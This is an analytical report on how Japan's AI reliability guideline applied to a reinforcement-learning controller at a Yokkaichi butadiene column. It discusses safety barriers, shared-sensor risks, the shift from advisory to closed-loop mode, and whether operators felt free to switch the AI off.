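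The guideline's executive summary tentatively sets the risk avoidance level at 0.1 and the performance level at 1, which leads to internal quality Level 1. At that level, developers must sample the whole range of normal operation but do not need training data for every abnormality. Few real abnormalities are on record, so developers add simulated ones for testing.

The detailed chapter on this example gives no level, and its assumptions do not lead to 0.1. It assumes that a person confirms the AI's decision, that interlocks exist, and that there is no external safety mechanism. The table's column for human confirmation contains only asterisks, 0.2 and 0. If a missed warning could still cause 5 million yen of damage with the interlocks in service, the table gives 0.2, which requires internal quality Level 2. The plant could reach 0.1 by adding an external safety mechanism, such as a rule-based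 monitor. The summary's figure is only an illustration, but a company that copied it would omit the stricter analysis and the pairwise cases.

### What it asks of systems that optimise operation

The guideline's chapter on "optimization of operation" comes closest to covering a learned controller. It deals with programs that use reinforcement learning and propose operating parameters to an operator. The chapter opens with a short description of Yokogawa's butadiene controller, which was then a "reference system" whose values people could accept or reject.

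For risk avoidance, the example requires that the system never take the equipment outside its safe operating specifications. Correspondingly, the AI component must keep each parameter within its specified range. This is easy to check, but it may not be enough where parameters interact. On a column with two valves, each valve could stay within its own range while the two together slowly raised the level.

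The chapter and its checklist also ask developers to:

- verify any simulator that supplies data
- include disturbances such as the weather
- test the program before operation begins, even though a reinforcement-learning program could in principle go into service untested and improve there
- limit the range of its output, because chasing the optimum to its limit can make operation less stable
- check the results regularly, and update the model when equipment or operating procedures change

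The general checklist adds a question about whether the system needs a way to detect and reject unsuitable inputs, such as those unlike anything in its training data. The question is one of the most useful for a learned controller, but at this point the developer only has to show that someone considered it.

The example assumes both an external safety mechanism and an independent emergency shutdown system, so the ministries assign no SIL and a risk-avoidance level between 0 and 0.2. They warn that the result may differ for similar systems. They also drop the requirement that the developer keep the permitted rate of dangerous proposals close to zero, provided the external mechanism and the operator would stop such proposals. A company could therefore follow the guideline through months of advisory mode without setting a strict limit on them.

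This example was not written for closed-loop mode. In their slides, the three ministries expected AI in plants to mainly support human judgement for the time being. A company that removes the operator from the loop can still use the general procedure, but it has to start again from the column for direct action.

### HAZOP, FMEA and management of change

According to FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, the second edition clarifies how the method relates to established hazard reviews such as HAZOP and FMEA. FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) lists the ways each part can fail and what would follow.

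The procedure uses the results of a hazard review in two steps. In step 1, they can allow the plant to skip a new SIL assessment, for instance if a HAZOP found no dangerous scenarios or found that the AI neither starts nor spreads one. In step 2, they help determine the worst harm. Assessors may use the review's findings to set the severity only if they can adequately justify them.

The reliability assessment therefore depends on the hazard review and cannot replace it. The Liaison Council notes that choosing the level corresponds to two steps in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, but that following the guideline does not mean that a plant conforms to that standard.

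The procedure does not specify how recent the hazard review must be. A HAZOP team that met before anyone proposed a learned controller would have had no reason to ask what happens if one holds back liquid in unfamiliar conditions. Its report might list no dangerous scenarios involving AI simply because the plant had no AI at the time. The example of a HAZOP that clears the AI system implies that the team knew about the system, and a careful plant would want such a review before skipping the SIL assessment.

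The ministries also exclude harm caused by introducing the AI rather than by its misjudgements. Even a reliable component can create new hazards when adding it alters equipment, systems or procedures. The plant must deal with these hazards through management of change, but the guideline contains no method for doing so.

### What goes on the record, and what is left out

The guideline divides the work into 14 steps, from setting the system's purpose to updating it in operation, and suggests which staff should do each. Those who look after the plant's control systems choose the risk-avoidance level, and the field manager reviews it. Environment and safety staff review the protective systems and the test results, but they are not listed as reviewers of the level. Reviewers need not have read the guideline. The roles are only examples, so a plant could easily add a safety specialist to the review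 of the level, which seems wise because so much depends on it. A vendor can lead the project, but the plant owner has to help assess the possible effects of a misjudgement.

A recording template accompanies the guideline. An assessor who fills it in properly has to commit to several things in writing:

- what the AI is for and which of its mistakes could cause harm
- how bad that harm could be
- whether a person stands between the AI and the plant
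- which other systems provide protection
- what the developer did, and when, to meet each internal quality requirement

FDMA counts seven completed examples that together cover all five of the guideline's uses of AI. One comes from Yokogawa and JSR, and another from ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks.

This is better than a vendor's assurance that it has tested its product, because an outsider can challenge each answer. The guideline is weakest on the final judgement of reliability. A company must show that other systems and people suitably limit what the AI is required to do, that the development process was appropriate, and that testing was sufficient. The guideline gives detailed help with the first two but sets no general number of tests or pass mark for the third. It suggests the failure range for SIL 1 as a possible reference for numerical targets, but acknowledges that the software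 part of the standard prescribes techniques instead of failure probabilities.

The guideline also covers only part of what could go wrong with a column. It leaves out hardware failures, other software, cyberattacks and staff procedures. The plant assesses each AI component separately, even when one feeds its output to another.

Of the three causes of a high level in the earlier HAZOP example, the guideline clearly covers only the learned controller's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. A shut outlet valve belongs in the ordinary hazard review. A level transmitter that reads too low is harder to place, because the transmitter is hardware, but the controller might respond to the false reading exactly as trained and still overfill the column. The checklist's question about unsuitable inputs could catch a wildly wrong reading. A slowly drifting transmitter would be harder to catch, since each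 reading could look normal.

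## What does the published assessment of the Yokkaichi controller say?

The Yokkaichi controller was one of seven cases in which companies tried out the guideline. In March 2021, the ministries released the results as a set of completed records, 信頼性評価実用例実施記録（7例）, and a short overview, the Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021). The summary covers the controller in four slides as example 5-2, from Yokogawa and JSR. The assessment details given here come from the summary.

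According to FDMA, the examples come from actual assessments under the guideline. These assessments also tested the guideline. The Mitsubishi Research Institute, which was the committee's secretariat, describes the trials in METI's *令和２年度新エネルギー等の保安規制高度化事業（プラントIT化促進に向けた調査）報告書* (2021). The organisers wanted to check the procedure and improve the explanations and forms for the second edition. The institute's contract covered three of the seven cases. These did not include the Yokkaichi controller, which was presumably assessed in parallel trials under METI's subsidy programme. The examples were published four months after the guideline's first edition, when the Yokkaichi project was about seven months old.

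### What the companies assessed

| Item | Entry for example 5-2 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Maintain quality through finer adjustments and use less energy |
| Functions | Do by AI control what operators do by hand, then adjust more finely than they can |
| Inputs | Plant data such as the feed to the column, temperature and amount of product |
| Output | Proposed operating parameters |
| Training data | Data from a process simulator |
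| Test data | One year of past data from the real plant |
| Final decision | The operator |

The list of the controller's inputs is open-ended, but the named examples do not include the liquid level or the weather. A HAZOP team therefore couldn't use the list to determine which faulty sensors might cause the controller to act wrongly.

The split between training and test data is sensible. If the developers had tested the controller only on the simulator, a mistake in the simulator would have affected both the training and the test and gone unnoticed. A year of plant data also covers every season, unlike the 35-day winter run.

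Neither kind of data could show how the real column would respond to the controller, so advisory mode mattered a great deal. Sakura did not date the six months of advisory operation, so it is unclear whether the assessors had any results from it.

### The requirements

The companies set three requirements for the whole system and matched each with one for the AI component:

| Type | The system must | The AI component must |
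|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Not cause conditions beyond the equipment's permitted safe operating specifications | Keep its output within the corresponding range |
| Risk avoidance | Give stable output under various conditions | Keep the prediction accuracy of operating parameters at or above a certain level |
| Performance | Use energy more efficiently than before | Propose parameters that keep energy indicators above a certain level |

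The range requirement is almost the same as the one in the guideline's general chapter on optimising operation. It covers the state of the column at system level but only the controller's output at component level, so somebody has to work out which outputs keep the column safe. Those outputs can change from hour to hour. For example, if a valve drains liquid from the foot of a column, a minimum opening large enough for the heaviest feed might empty the column when the feed is light, while a smaller minimum might let it overfill when the feed is heavy. In that case no fixed range is safe in all conditions, so either the limits have to vary with the feed or something else has to monitor the liquid level. It is not clear from the summary which kind of limit the companies chose.

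The accuracy requirement is harder to understand. An engineer can check a program's prediction of a pipe's thickness by measuring the pipe. In reinforcement learning, however, the training data contain no correct answers, as the Liaison Council explains in the guideline. The companies might have compared the controller's proposals with what operators did in the past year, but a controller that had found a better way to run the column would then score badly, and the unusual valve moves that later surprised the staff would count as errors.

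Accuracy is also a poor measure of stability. If the operators held a valve at 50% and the controller switched between 48% and 52% every few minutes, the controller would stay within two percentage points of their setting without ever settling. The Japanese original, *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), is closer to "produces output in a stable manner", which could refer to steady valve settings, consistent quality or simply a program that keeps working.

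The assessment sets no requirement for the quality of the butadiene, although maintaining quality is part of the stated purpose. It also doesn't require the controller to recognise unfamiliar conditions. ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks included such a requirement in example 5-1, which covers a system at a different company. That system must indicate when the plant is outside the range of conditions covered in training, and must rarely mistake unfamiliar conditions for familiar ones.

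The need was more obvious in example 5-1, because that system's output goes directly to the plant. At Yokkaichi, an operator who saw odd weather or an unusual feed could ignore the controller's advice. Once the controller ran in closed-loop mode, the operator could no longer do this for each individual move.

### What is missing

Anyone who wanted to check the companies' conclusions would need several things that the summary does not contain:

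- hazard scenarios, meaning what could happen to the column if the controller misjudged
- the severity of each scenario, and the risk-avoidance level that followed from it
- numerical limits on the output and a figure for the required accuracy
- the criteria for accepting the controller, and its test results
- the names of the reviewers

An overview of seven cases has to leave a lot out, so these gaps do not show that the companies skipped the work. The Liaison Council says in the guideline that the completed records list the staff involved. It quotes one performance level from the ENEOS Corporation case, a 2 for production and energy efficiency, but no level for Yokkaichi.

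The other protection on the column is just as unclear. Each example has a diagram with one box for an external safety mechanism and another for independent safety systems. JGC, an engineering company that assessed a program for predicting pipe corrosion, filled in the first box with its existing corrosion calculations. The Yokkaichi diagram keeps the standard wording in both boxes, including "interlocks, alarm systems, etc." as examples of independent systems, so it doesn't establish whether the column had an external safety mechanism at the time.

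METI's case collection from the subsidy programme does not fill these gaps. In it, the ministry mentions a safety evaluation from various angles but does not name the angles.

### The assessed system had an operator in the loop

Example 5-2 describes an advisory system, in which the operator judges from experience whether the proposed parameters are appropriate. In January 2022, ten months after the assessment came out, the controller's output began going to the valves without anyone approving it first. A revised model went into use that April. ENEOS Materials later formally adopted the controller for what Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI* calls "direct control of a plant".

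The reliability assessment published by the ministries does not cover the closed-loop controller, though readers could easily think it does. It carries both companies' names, and it was already public when Yokogawa presented the 35-day run as proof that reinforcement-learning AI can work safely in a real plant.

The companies openly include "automatic operation" in their list of functions, and one of the benefits they expect is fewer people on duty around the clock. Few plants could reduce staffing this way if an operator still had to approve every setting.

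The Liaison Council dealt with future automation more clearly in another of the seven examples, in which Mitsubishi Chemical and NEC assessed a program that grades corrosion in photographs of pipes. A maintenance engineer checks the program's grades. According to a note on the diagram, which has no equivalent in Example 5-2, the human role would move to stricter columns of the level-setting table if engineers stopped checking the pipes that the program graded as sound.

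Under the guideline, a revised design goes back to the start of the level-setting procedure, with the new human role as one of the inputs. At internal quality Level 1, a developer who retrains a component offline must apply the quality checks on the other seven axes again. At Level 2, before the update, the developer must also rerun the tests from the original development to make sure that quality has not fallen.

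If the companies kept following the guideline, the April 2022 model should have gone through some of these checks. JSR evaluated the control system's safety for the 2022 trial, so it may well have a newer internal assessment. The ministries' seven examples could not include it because they all date from March 2021.

### What removing the operator's approval could do to the level

The guideline's procedure makes it possible to work out how the risk-avoidance level might have changed between advisory and closed-loop mode. The summary does not supply the necessary inputs, so all of the following are assumptions:

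- **Assumed need for a SIL assessment:** none at the first step, in either mode.
- **Assumed human role:** in advisory mode, the AI informs and a person decides, as in the guideline's own example of optimising operation. In closed-loop mode, the output acts directly.
- **Assumed external safety mechanism:** the column has one that meets the guideline's conditions in both modes.
- **Assumed performance level:** 1 in both modes.
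- **Assumed worst harm:** one of the four possibilities below, with the interlocks and other independent protection in service.

| Assumed worst harm from a misjudgement | Advisory mode | Closed-loop mode |
|---|---|---|
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 |
| A scratch that people could easily avoid | 0.1, lowered to 0 | 0.2, lowered to 0.1 |
| 20 million yen of direct damage | 0.2, lowered to 0.1 | * |
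| A death | * | * |

In the 20 million yen case, the controller is at level 0.1 in advisory mode, which requires internal quality Level 1. In closed-loop mode, the table shows an asterisk, so the plant has to change the design or do a SIL assessment, even if it decided at the first step that it didn't need one. The one-step reduction for an external safety mechanism doesn't apply to an asterisk, but the SIL assessment can take the mechanism into account.

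The result then depends on how much of the safety function the assessment assigns to the controller:

- No SIL gives a risk-avoidance level of 0.2 and requires internal quality Level 2.
- SIL 1 gives a risk-avoidance level of 1 and requires internal quality Level 3.
- SIL 2 or higher means that the plant has to change the design.

Removing the operator's approval would therefore raise the internal quality requirement by at least one level, even if the controller's code stayed the same. At Level 1, developers record how they selected their simulator and check its track record. At Level 2, they also evaluate its reliability through inspections or experiments. At Level 3, they have to test or formally verify the trained model's behaviour in the actual environment.

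If the worst harm is insignificant, the controller stays at level 0 even when the loop is closed. The assessment therefore depends on the severity rating, which is one of the things missing from the summary.

The bottom row has an asterisk in both columns, but the SIL assessment itself could still come out differently. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous setting once a year, and the operator fails to stop one in ten, the failure rate that HSE usually assumes for people. In advisory mode, the column would receive

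1 per year × 0.1 = 0.1 dangerous settings per year.

In closed-loop mode, it would receive one per year. To keep the accident frequency the same, the remaining protection would have to fail a tenth as often. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities, so the plant could need protection one SIL higher.

This calculation slightly overstates the risk of closed-loop mode, because an operator who no longer approves each move may still notice a rising level and take over. The guideline's simple table also omits this possibility.

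### Who wrote the guideline and who applied it

Kobuchi of Yokogawa and Masutani of JSR both sat on the guideline committee, and the Yokkaichi project began about halfway through the committee's eight meetings. The Liaison Council lists 20 members, of whom 13 worked for companies that run plants, build them or supply technology. The other seven came from universities, public research institutes and the High Pressure Gas Safety Institute of Japan.

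It made sense to involve people like Kobuchi and Masutani because few people in 2020 understood both reinforcement learning and the operation of a butadiene column. A committee without them could easily have demanded evidence that nobody can produce. JSR also had more to lose from an explosion at Yokkaichi than any outside assessor did. Companies that tried out the first edition found things to improve in the second.

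The problem is that mostly the same companies helped to write the guideline and supplied its examples. Nine companies provided the seven examples, and all but Seibu Oil had someone on the committee. Yokogawa contributed to three of the examples. Its butadiene controller opens the guideline's chapter on optimising operation, so it is not surprising that the controller fits the guideline well.

The committee made at least one choice that favoured systems of this kind when it put programs that propose operating parameters in the most lenient column of the level-setting table. There may be sound engineering reasons for this, and there is no sign that Kobuchi or Masutani pushed for it. But according to METI, the committee met in closed session, so outsiders can't tell who argued for what.

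Both men also helped promote the wider policy. Masutani was one of five company representatives on a METI panel that drew up a plan for bringing digital technology into high-pressure gas plants. In January 2021, Kobuchi spoke about how useful the guideline was in practice at a seminar for which 1,396 people registered.

Safety officials from all three ministries observed the committee's work. Kanagawa Prefecture's observer came from its fire and safety section, but the observers from Mie Prefecture and Yokkaichi City, where the column stands, came from industry and commerce departments.

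The guideline does not require an outside assessor. The Liaison Council says quality assurance staff "may need" to be suitably independent of the developers, and refers companies to their existing safety standards for the degree of independence. In its example division of work, the AI vendor employs both the people who build the component and the people who check it, and the plant owner or a system supplier checks the whole system.

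JSR may have had more influence at Yokkaichi than this suggests. The Council describes four of the seven examples as vendor-led, and the butadiene controller is not one of them. The summary names only the companies, so it is unclear whether Kobuchi or Masutani took part in the assessment.

The argument for relying on insiders is strongest for the controller's training and testing, where an outsider might struggle to judge whether the data were good enough. It is much weaker for the severity rating, which depends on what happens if the column overfills and whether the interlocks would stop it. An experienced process safety engineer could judge that without knowing how Yokogawa's algorithm, FKDPP, works, but would need the plant's hazard review and access to the people who run the column.

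## What stood between the AI and an accident?

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa have named most of the safeguards on the butadiene column but have published none of their settings. Yokogawa (2022) mentions existing interlocks and other safety functions, and Sakura's talk, reported in Control Global, adds rule-based limits and alarms. How much protection each one gives depends on the mistake the controller makes.

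### Only two valves

The simplest safeguard was to let the controller operate very little equipment. As long as the DCS accepts the controller's commands for only two valves, the controller cannot stop a pump or change a pressure setpoint. This also makes the hazard review easier, because the team can go through each valve opening too far, closing too far or sticking, and then consider the two together.

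Ordinary controllers still ran most of the process. The Liaison Council's Japanese summary of the 2021 assessment mentions PID loops and multivariable model predictive control at the plant. Such loops can correct some of the AI's mistakes, for instance by adding cooling at the top of the column when there is too much heat at the bottom. They can also hide a mistake for a while, because the pressure would look normal until the cooling valve was fully open, and then it could rise quickly.

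Even two valves can be enough to cause an accident, depending on which valves they are, and these two affected both the liquid level and the heat supply.

### Limits on the output

An output limit is a line or two of ordinary code between the controller and the valve. If the controller asks for an opening *a*, and the engineers allow anything from *L* to *H*, the valve receives

min(max(*a*, *L*), *H*).

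If the upper limit *H* is 70%, a request for 95% is reduced to 70%. This limit catches extreme outputs, whether they come from a software fault or from conditions the controller wasn't trained on, and engineers can write it without understanding the controller.

A fixed range for a valve doesn't prevent mistakes inside that range. A steam valve opening that suits a freezing night with a heavy feed could boil off far too much liquid on a warm afternoon with a light one, but a fixed range has to allow it both times. The Yokkaichi controller worked in summer and winter, so if each valve had one fixed range, those ranges were probably wide.

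More elaborate rules would catch more mistakes. A rule could limit each valve to two percentage points of movement every 15 minutes. Going from 40% to 60% would then take two and a half hours, and someone might notice. But the rule would also slow the controller when the column needed a quick response, such as after a sudden loss of waste heat. Other rules could cap the total heat from both sources, or lower the maximum when the feed is light. If the engineers kept adding such rules, they would eventually be writing the control logic for these valves, which the plant had already failed to do.

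Winther and Fredriksen (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. A monitor that checks an AI's output will reject some choices that are better than the conventional ones, which limits how clever the AI can be. They see more promise in monitoring the state of the plant and stepping in as late as possible, which works if the plant changes slowly enough.

Sakura calls the Yokkaichi safeguards "rule-based limits", which could mean any of these.

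Yokogawa's list of products for the trial includes an interface package called Exaopc and separate software for the operators' screen, which suggests that the AI ran outside the DCS and sent commands to it. If so, the location of the limits also matters, because limits inside the DCS would keep working if the AI's computer failed, while limits on that computer might fail with it. A frozen computer could also leave its last command in place while conditions in the column changed, and the limits would not prevent this if the command was within them. A watchdog timer, which raises an alarm when new commands stop arriving, would detect the problem. The companies do not describe their planned responses to malfunctions, which may have included such a timer.

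### Alarms, interlocks and safety instrumentation

An alarm responds to the column's condition rather than to the command, so it can catch a bad command that the output limits let through. It works only if the measurement is correct and an operator has enough time to act. Neither company gives the DCS alarm thresholds or says whether anyone adjusted them for the new controller.

Interlocks work without the operator, but a footnote in the 2022 release defines an interlock as a mechanism that "prevents startup unless certain conditions are fulfilled". Such a mechanism can stop someone from starting a pump against a closed valve. A running column that is slowly losing its liquid would need an interlock that trips during operation. The column may well have had some of these too, since the companies also mention interlocking functions for accident prevention. However, they give no example of a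 condition that would have stopped the column during the 35 days.

Plant staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries about the AI, partly because the plant is "equipped with safety instrumentation". That probably means a safety instrumented system, and it would be surprising if a butadiene plant did not have one. The 2022 release mentions safety instrumented systems only in a footnote about what Yokogawa's DCS can work with. Its description of the trial names emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. Fire protection mostly limits the damage after a leak or ignition, unlike a barrier that closes the steam valve in time to prevent either. Neither company has published what would trip the shutdown system on this column or which valves it would close.

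The published accounts of the trial do not mention relief valves either, though a pressurised column would normally have them. For their separate trial, ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks included "interlock, safety valves, etc." in the system diagram, which appears in FDMA's English version of the seven assessments.

METI's case collection describes another possible layer of protection, an AI system that the Yokkaichi project built to monitor the state of the process. The companies hoped eventually to run a separate AI that would assess the whole process and the controller's effect in real time. Such monitoring could detect slow changes that fixed alarm thresholds miss, but it might depend on the same sensors as the controller. The companies do not mention it in their accounts of the 35-day run.

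Before the controller takes over, the plant's technical team checks that it "correctly interfaces with all related safety and alarm systems", according to Hasegawa's article in Chemical Processing. This necessary check can show, for example, that an interlock still closes a valve when the AI commands it to open, but not that the interlock's threshold is right for the mistakes the AI is likely to make.

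### Following one bad command

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the level transmitter at the foot of the column starts to drift upward by one percentage point an hour. The controller keeps the reading at its 50% target by opening a heating valve slightly too far, which boils off extra liquid. The low-level alarm is set at 25%, and an interlock shuts off the heat at 15%.

| Hours of drift | Reading | True level | Alarm and interlock on the same transmitter | Alarm and interlock on a second transmitter |
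|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | Silent | Silent |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | Silent | Silent |
| 25 | 50% | 25% | Silent | Alarm sounds |
| 35 | 50% | 15% | Silent | Interlock shuts off the heat |

The output limits never take effect, because the valve is only a few percentage points too far open. Limiting how fast the valve can move would not help either. The controller appears to perform excellently throughout, because the recorded level never leaves the 5% band in which the Yokkaichi controller normally works.

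If the alarm and interlock use the drifting transmitter, the column's protection depends on other measurements. Temperature readings may look odd, or the product may fail its specification. If the column produces vapour faster than the condenser can liquefy it, the pressure rises, and a pressure trip or relief valve can act. But a column can also lose its liquid at normal pressure, which triggers neither the trip nor the valve.

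A PID loop would follow the false reading too, but the fault might be easier to notice under PID control. An experienced operator knows roughly how far open a valve should be on a given day, so an unusual position is a reason to suspect the transmitter. This would have been a weaker clue once the Yokkaichi staff had got used to the AI's surprising valve movements.

A learned controller might also do better than PID here. It has other inputs and, depending on its training, could respond less to a level reading that conflicts with them. Engineers could test this by feeding it false readings in the simulator, but neither company has reported doing so.

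### Why a shared sensor is such a problem

Suppose the controller's transmitter drifts like this once in ten years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the interlock fails one time in a hundred. With separate transmitters for control, alarm and interlock, the column would run dry

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times per year.

If the alarm shares the controller's transmitter, it is useless against this fault, and the frequency rises to 0.001 per year. If the interlock shares it too, the plant still nominally has three layers, but the frequency rises to 0.1 per year, a thousand times higher than with three separate transmitters.

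Akai insists on separate control and safety systems. Under IEC 61511, a sensor or valve should not serve both systems if its failure would upset the process and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. Engineers also have to look for less obvious links between the systems, such as a shared power supply or a technician who miscalibrates the transmitters in both.

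By this standard, how much protection the Yokkaichi interlocks offer depends on where they run. Yokogawa says that its CENTUM VP, the plant's DCS, includes interlocking functions. An interlock that runs in the DCS may share hardware and sensors with the control it is supposed to back up, whereas one in a separate safety system should not. The phrase "existing interlocks" could refer to either.

The learned controller need not make the protection layers less independent. If it only reads values from the DCS and sends back two valve openings, the safety system can stay unchanged. A reviewer mainly needs to confirm that the new software cannot change alarm settings, bypass an interlock or overload the network that carries the alarms.

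ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. Yokkaichi belongs in the last category. ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. This refers to AI in the safety system, so a plant can comply with such a ban and still let an AI run the column.

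The document is a technical report, so it offers methods rather than requirements that a plant could pass or fail. Most of it concerns AI inside the safety function, but its chapter on control measures includes two ideas that would suit a column: mechanisms for detecting when to switch away from the AI, and a supervision function that keeps the system's behaviour within safe limits. ISO/IEC also warn that as a model receives more ordinary data, it can move away from "less frequent, but still real, behaviours", and the column most needs its other protection when those occur.

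### "Never the only safety barrier"

Sakura said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Asked in a 2023 interview, Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, whether companies trust AI with their operations, Tanoguchi said Yokogawa had reassured the operators by ensuring safety with existing interlocks and other safety functions.

If the other barriers are independent, a bad command can cause an accident only when they fail too, which is a good argument against demanding a perfect AI. Winther and Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, go further and argue that when a separate safety function protects the plant, strange behaviour by the AI will mostly trigger that function more often. They see this as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem, because the plant loses production but nobody gets hurt. They would even let the AI keep learning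 while it runs.

However, their example starts with a conventional controller that works fairly well and does not trigger the safety function too often. A monitor watches the plant and returns control to the conventional controller when the AI performs badly. Yokkaichi had no such controller for these two valves, so the fallback was for a person to adjust them by hand.

The distinction between reliability and safety also becomes blurred when the barriers have to act often. Engineers choose a barrier for an expected number of demands, meaning occasions when it has to act. Suppose an interlock fails without anyone noticing once in 50 years on average, and technicians test it every year. It is then out of action about 1% of the time. If there are *D* demands a year at random times, and no other layer helps, the accident frequency is

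0.02 × (1 − (1 − e^(−*D*)) / *D*) per year.

The part in brackets is the chance that a demand arrives after the interlock has failed but before the next test. One demand every ten years gives about 0.001 accidents a year, one a year gives 0.007, and ten a year gives 0.018. The accident frequency can never exceed 0.02 a year, because the interlock has to fail first. So the interlock does limit the harm a bad controller can do, as Sakura's argument implies, but that limit is about twenty times the accident frequency at the original rate of demands.

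A new controller can also change how quickly demands on the safeguards develop and when they occur. In the earlier example, ten percentage points separate the alarm from the interlock. The operator has ten minutes to respond if the level falls by one point a minute, but just over three if both valves move the wrong way together and it falls by three points a minute. The AI's ability to operate both valves at once helps with control but could also make a mistake develop faster. The AI's mistakes might also cluster in a storm or after a loss of steam, when the operators are already busy.

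The old barriers also changed somewhat. In the introduction to their guideline, FDMA and the other ministries point out that people, as well as equipment, have performed the safety function in plants. An operator who adjusts two valves every 15 minutes has a reason to look at the column each time. The operator could have noticed a drifting transmitter during these checks, even though no diagram of the safety systems would show them as a barrier.

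The change could just as well have reduced the demands. Operators had been making about 35,000 rounds of adjustments a year, and some of those must have been mistakes. Yokogawa and JSR list preventing such errors as a safety benefit, and a steadier level should set off fewer alarms. The column is quite possibly safer now than under manual control.

The companies' published accounts of Yokkaichi give no count of alarms, interlock trips or emergency shutdowns before or after the AI took over, and do not mention a revised calculation of accident frequency. The closest they come to describing such a check is a line in the 2022 release that makes JSR responsible for considering the safety systems needed to introduce AI control in actual plants. JSR could have done this thoroughly, including a review of the demand rates, without publishing any of it.

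The operating results do not show how well the safety barriers work. Kanokogi told reporters that Yokogawa's procedure for assuring safety "has worked fine" (Koul, 2022, *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious*), but the companies have not reported any case in which the barriers had to act. If the controller made no dangerous mistakes during the trial, the barriers were not needed and their performance is still unknown. Sakura reports more than four years without "model-related problems", but it is unclear whether an interlock trip after an odd valve movement would count as one.

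ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks came closer to setting a measurable target. In their assessment, they aimed to bring the number of DCS alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible, a goal with no equivalent in the Yokkaichi assessment. They classed it as a performance goal, and a controller could meet it while staying just below the alarm thresholds, but it at least requires someone to count the alarms.

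ENEOS Materials could probably count the level alarms and trips on this column easily. A DCS normally records its alarms, and plants following IEC 61511 are expected to compare the actual demands on their safety functions with the number assumed in the design. Comparing the counts for the two years before January 2022 and the four years after would show whether the plant relied on its other barriers more often under AI control.

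## Could the operators take over, and did they?

The operators at Yokkaichi could switch off the learned controller, but ENEOS Materials reports that they never did during the 35-day run. They did phone several times to ask whether they were allowed to switch it off.

### What taking over meant

In advisory mode, the operators didn't need an override. The controller proposed a setting for each valve, and an operator who accepted it typed it into the DCS, as Sakura explained in Control Global. A proposal the operator didn't accept had no effect.

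In March 2022, JSR told a METI panel on high-pressure gas safety that operators had spent three months working the valves as the AI instructed, according to the panel's minutes, *スマート保安官民協議会高圧ガス保安部会（第３回）議事録* (2022). Sakura's figure of six months for this stage may include an earlier step, in which the system ran at the plant on live data and engineers only watched its output.

"As the AI instructed" suggests less screening than Sakura's account does. Engineers who want to see how the column responds to the AI have a good reason to ask operators to follow it unless something looks dangerous. At the old pace of one round every 15 minutes, three months comes to about 8,600 rounds. Operators who have entered the AI's numbers that many times know well how it usually behaves, but they are also used to following it.

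During those three months, product quality varied and the level at the bottom of the column swung too much, so engineers analysed the model's behaviour and changed the model. For closed-loop mode they chose the version with the smallest swings, although something still ran higher at times than it had under the operators. JSR told the panel that this tendency continued during the 35 days without harming quality. The minutes don't make clear whether JSR meant the liquid level. If so, the error was towards overfilling.

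In closed-loop mode, an operator could stop the AI and return to what the staff called "normal DCS operation", which for these two valves meant setting them by hand. JSR told the panel that both valves belong to the reboiler, so whoever took over would have to control both the column's heat and its level, possibly just after the AI had upset them.

### The phone calls

Yokogawa interviewed four employees from the production team, including its manager and deputy manager. One, whom Yokogawa doesn't identify, recalled that operators had phoned several times during the 35 days to check whether they could switch the controller off. The employee thought the operators were nervous at first because the controller was moving the valves in ways that were new to them.

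The employee didn't mention what the operators were told on the calls. Sakura reports 840 hours without a manual takeover, and JSR told the METI panel that nobody touched the two valves. If both are right, the AI stayed on after every call.

That may have been the right decision each time. An odd valve movement is not an emergency, and stopping the AI is also risky, because a worried operator then has to steady the column by hand. A colleague who knew the project could ask about the level and the temperatures and suggest waiting a few minutes. All the product met its specification, so there is no sign that anyone waited too long.

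The calls could also mean that some operators had a switch they didn't feel free to use. Operators routinely stop conventional automation. In their 2022 release, Yokogawa and JSR describe experienced operators at many companies who halt PID or APC when rain suddenly cools a plant and change the settings themselves, presumably without phoning anyone first.

The trial also gave people a reason to leave the AI on. Because a scheduled shutdown fixed the end of the run, any interruption would have prevented the companies from announcing 35 consecutive days of AI control. The operators could understand this without being pressured, and few people would want to spoil a world first because a valve looked strange.

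The operators also could not easily consult a Yokogawa engineer in person, because COVID-19 limited the two teams to online meetings until the final debriefing. Yokogawa's staff followed the data closely and commented on it every day, which helps improve a model but is too slow for deciding whether to stop it.

The calls look more like sensible caution than near misses. But they also show that the people who would have to act in an emergency weren't sure they had the authority to act alone. A plant could fix this with a written rule that any operator may stop the AI for any reason and explain afterwards. It would also have to honor that rule in practice, and count a trial with several unnecessary stops as a success. The companies' published accounts don't include criteria for stopping the AI or identify who could make that decision.

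### Telling a fault from a clever move

An operator also has to recognise that something is wrong, which is harder if the controller often does surprising things that turn out well. Yokogawa lists "explainable operation" among FKDPP's benefits, but an explanation that satisfies an engineer after an afternoon studying the data may not help an operator while a valve is closing.

If the AI makes three moves a day that surprise an operator, and one dangerous mistake a year that looks much the same, only about one surprising move in 1,100 is dangerous. An operator who stopped the AI every time would nearly always be wrong, and would soon learn not to. Yokkaichi's staff say the operators now feel comfortable leaving the valves to FKDPP. That's reasonable after years of good results, but it also means a strange movement no longer prompts a phone call.

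The column's level would be a better signal. The controller normally keeps it within about 5% of its target, so the plant could tell operators to take over if it stays outside that band for, say, ten minutes. Operators could follow this rule without understanding the AI's reasoning. The rule would fail if the level transmitter were wrong, so it would need a second condition for taking over, such as two transmitters disagreeing.

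The project's process-monitoring AI might also help, as might a second system that, according to METI's case collection, measures how well the AI control is working. METI doesn't describe what an operator would see on either system when the controller began to go wrong.

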